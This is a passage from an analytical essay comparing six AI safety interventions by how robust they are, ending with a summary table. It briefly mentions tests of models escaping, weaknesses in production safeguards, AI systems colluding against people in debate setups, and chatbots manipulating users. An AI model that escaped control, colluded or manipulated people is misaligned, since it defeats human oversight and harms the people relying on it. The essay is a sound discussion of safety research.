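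Attack tests can measure progress in preventing theft. The tests OpenAI ran with its own agents before it resumed training in October 2026 were about models escaping rather than being stolen, but they show that deliberate attacks can expose real weaknesses at a leading developer. Implementation robustness is therefore fairly strong for the narrow aim of preventing theft. Outcome robustness is weak because the benefit of preventing theft depends on whether the owner is safer than the likely thieves.

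### Independent evaluation and transparency

Toner recommended making AI companies disclose more, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Supporters hope outsiders will find dangers that a company misses or hides.

An evaluation can do harm if it gives a dangerous model a clean report, because the company may then deploy the model more widely. It can also do harm by stopping something useful. DiGiovanni points out that an action can fail the strict test merely because it prevents someone else's gamble. Suppose a critical report does 10 units of good by itself but leads a company not to release a tool for defending computer networks. If releasing the tool could have done anything from 50 units of harm to 50 units of good, the report's total effect ranges from +60 to −40.

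Evaluators can reduce the danger of false confidence by stating what they did not test. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's production safeguards. OpenAI says it has patched them, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. Evaluations can also cause harm, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

Outcome robustness is fairly strong, since people with very different values can use accurate information about dangerous models. Implementation robustness is mixed and depends on whether evaluators can choose their tests, contain the models, publish their findings and check the fixes.

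### Training people and saving money for later

*Capacity-building* means giving a field more people, money or knowledge to use later. Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, argues that many recent hires at large safety organisations would do more good by starting or joining capacity-building groups. If you persuade an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety, you nearly double your own lifetime impact. Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

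Bergal's evidence includes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Her team asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, and 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded. University groups came first, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* also cites a Coefficient Giving survey with a similar result. Bergal warns that respondents knew the funder was asking, and that her team found some of them through capacity-building organisations.

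The founder of ML4Good, a training programme, reports in *Best practices already exist* (2026) that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in AI safety. He advises readers to discount the claim because of his role. The figures suggest that training programmes change careers, but they don't measure whether the resulting work does good.

The strongest objection is that the programmes also supply people to AI companies. One commenter on Bergal's post wrote that capacity-building has probably done strong net harm so far, if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts among its results. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the movement for those companies should also credit it with the wider effort to prevent catastrophe. She expects future effects on AI capabilities to be small, because AI now attracts so much money and talent.

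Another commenter defended training with a hypothetical example of 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme added 500 people to each group, capability researchers would outnumber safety researchers by 7 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. The commenter considered an even split of trainees very pessimistic. In an analysis of alumni of MATS, a research training programme, 49% were working on alignment or control and 1.4% on capabilities. Someone from MATS gave a less favourable ratio of eight safety jobs to one capability job, based on career data over time.

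A better ratio of safety to capability researchers may not lower the risk, because the extra capability researchers still bring dangerous AI forward. Suppose progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, as it does with computing power in Gan's model. Adding 500 capability researchers to 10,000 would then shorten an 18-month takeoff period by about 0.4 months. At 2.1 percentage points a month, this would raise the risk by about 0.9 points, which the 500 safety researchers added with them would have to offset. If only one capability researcher were added for every eight safety researchers, the same 500 safety researchers would have to offset only about 0.1 points.

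Training may also take too long. One commenter guessed that half the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, but Bergal says many newcomers do useful work in less than a year.

Saving money avoids sending people to AI companies, but the money may be less useful later. Another commenter expects Anthropic's wealthy staff and investors to donate much more soon, which would leave the field short of good people rather than money. DiGiovanni also notes that someone who waits and thinks may find an action that is better than nothing, but no better than what they would have done anyway.

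Implementation robustness is fairly strong if the goal is only to change people's careers, but weak if the goal is to change them in the right direction. Outcome robustness is also weak, because extra people and money are only as useful as the projects they support.

### Tools for a verified slowdown

Companies and countries may refuse to slow down because they cannot check whether their rivals are slowing down too. Monitoring how much computing power each developer uses might help. A commenter on Bergal's post recommends building tools that help nations, companies or politicians coordinate. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, companies find it harder to sustain a slower pace when they can hide their best AI models for longer, which gives these ideas some support.

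The same tools could enforce a permanent ban or help a government control everyone else's computers. Suppose a monitoring system raises the chance of a useful slowdown by 10 percentage points, the slowdown would do 100 units of good, and lasting repression would do 500 units of harm. The system then does net harm if it raises the chance of repression by more than 2 percentage points.

Designers can limit this danger by building systems that report only what an agreement requires, such as total computing power, and by giving several countries joint control over them. But a later government may remove those limits.

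Political interest is growing. *Best practices already exist* counts 39 members of the US Congress, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, compared with a handful in early 2023. However, discussing a danger is a much smaller step than accepting inspections. Outcome robustness is mixed, because a slowdown is good on some views but not on others, and implementation robustness is weak until rivals have tested such tools on each other.

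### Preventing the worst suffering and making AI cooperative

Preventing torture on a vast scale is good on almost every moral view, including views that disagree about whether human survival is good. People who give extra weight to suffering often favour work to prevent it, and Oesterheld's argument about distant civilisations supports making AI cooperative.

Cooperation is less straightforward, because AI systems might cooperate with one another against people. Dung and Mai list this collusion as a weakness of three of their seven techniques, including debate, in which two systems are supposed to expose each other's mistakes. Promoting cooperation might also lead to *commitment races*, in which each side hurries to make a threat or demand that it cannot withdraw. In a comment on DiGiovanni's summary, Schmied remained sceptical that such dangers outweigh the intuitive benefits of promoting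 wisdom, cooperation and altruism, though he had thought about them only briefly.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing narrow tasks, such as checking before training starts that nobody has reversed the sign of a reward. The 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that adding stories about well-behaved AI to the training text can improve models' behavior, but it did not test whether the models cooperate with one another.

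Of the six actions, preventing extreme suffering has the strongest outcome robustness, while cooperation's is mixed. Implementation robustness is weak, except for narrow technical checks.

### AI tools for reasoning and forecasting

Karnofsky hopes that AI systems will improve risk assessment. Better tools could help officials, whatever their values, notice a danger sooner or find a mistake in a plan.

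They could also help a company win a race, or persuade people of false claims that nobody can check. Dung and Mai find that four of the seven techniques they examine may fail if judging an answer is not much easier than producing it. Judging an argument about the distant future is not much easier than producing one, because no result arrives in time to correct it.

One possible solution is *Scientist AI*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. The system would explain observations and answer questions, stating how uncertain it is, without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai find fewer clear weaknesses in it than in any other technique they compare. Its main weakness is that it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have reason not to use it. Dung and Mai add that even a superintelligent chatbot without goals might manipulate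 people or help someone misuse it.

Implementation robustness is fairly strong for forecasts that people can check within a few years, but weak for claims about the distant future. Outcome robustness is mixed because better reasoning also helps people with bad aims.

### Whether any candidate survives

None of the six passes the strict test as a broad category, because each would do net harm under some reasonable belief. DiGiovanni expects other interventions to fail too, and invites readers to try his analysis on the one they favour. Narrow versions do better because they have fewer ways to backfire, as with a check for reversed rewards compared with a campaign to make all AI cooperative.

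A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy complained that almost every AI project he examined seemed nearly as likely to do harm as good, which left him with little except "meta" work, such as training people to do other projects. But those people will later have to choose among the same projects. If the average project does harm, Bergal's multiplier applies to that harm too, and persuading a friend to join you doubles the damage. Meta work avoids the problem only if the people it supports will know more or choose better.

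The team is best placed to help with independent evaluation, which it can do by letting outsiders attack its method. Suppose this prevents 5 catastrophes per million futures in every scenario. It then passes the strict test but is incomparable with sharing the method with conditions, which prevents 30, 22, 12 or 4, depending on the scenario. If the effects add up, doing both prevents 35, 27, 17 or 9, which is better than either alone under every belief about the scenarios.

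| Action | Strongest way it could do harm | Outcome robustness | Implementation robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Protects an owner who seizes power | Weak | Fairly strong against theft |
| Independent evaluation and transparency | Gives false confidence or stops a useful release | Fairly strong | Mixed |
| Training people and saving money | Supplies AI companies with talent | Weak | Fairly strong for changing careers, weak for improving results |
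| Tools for a verified slowdown | Makes lasting repression easier | Mixed | Weak so far |
| Preventing the worst suffering and making AI cooperative | Helps AI systems collude or starts commitment races | Strong for suffering, mixed for cooperation | Weak, except for narrow checks |
| Tools for reasoning and forecasting | Helps people with bad aims or spreads convincing errors | Mixed | Fairly strong for short-term forecasts, weak for the distant future |
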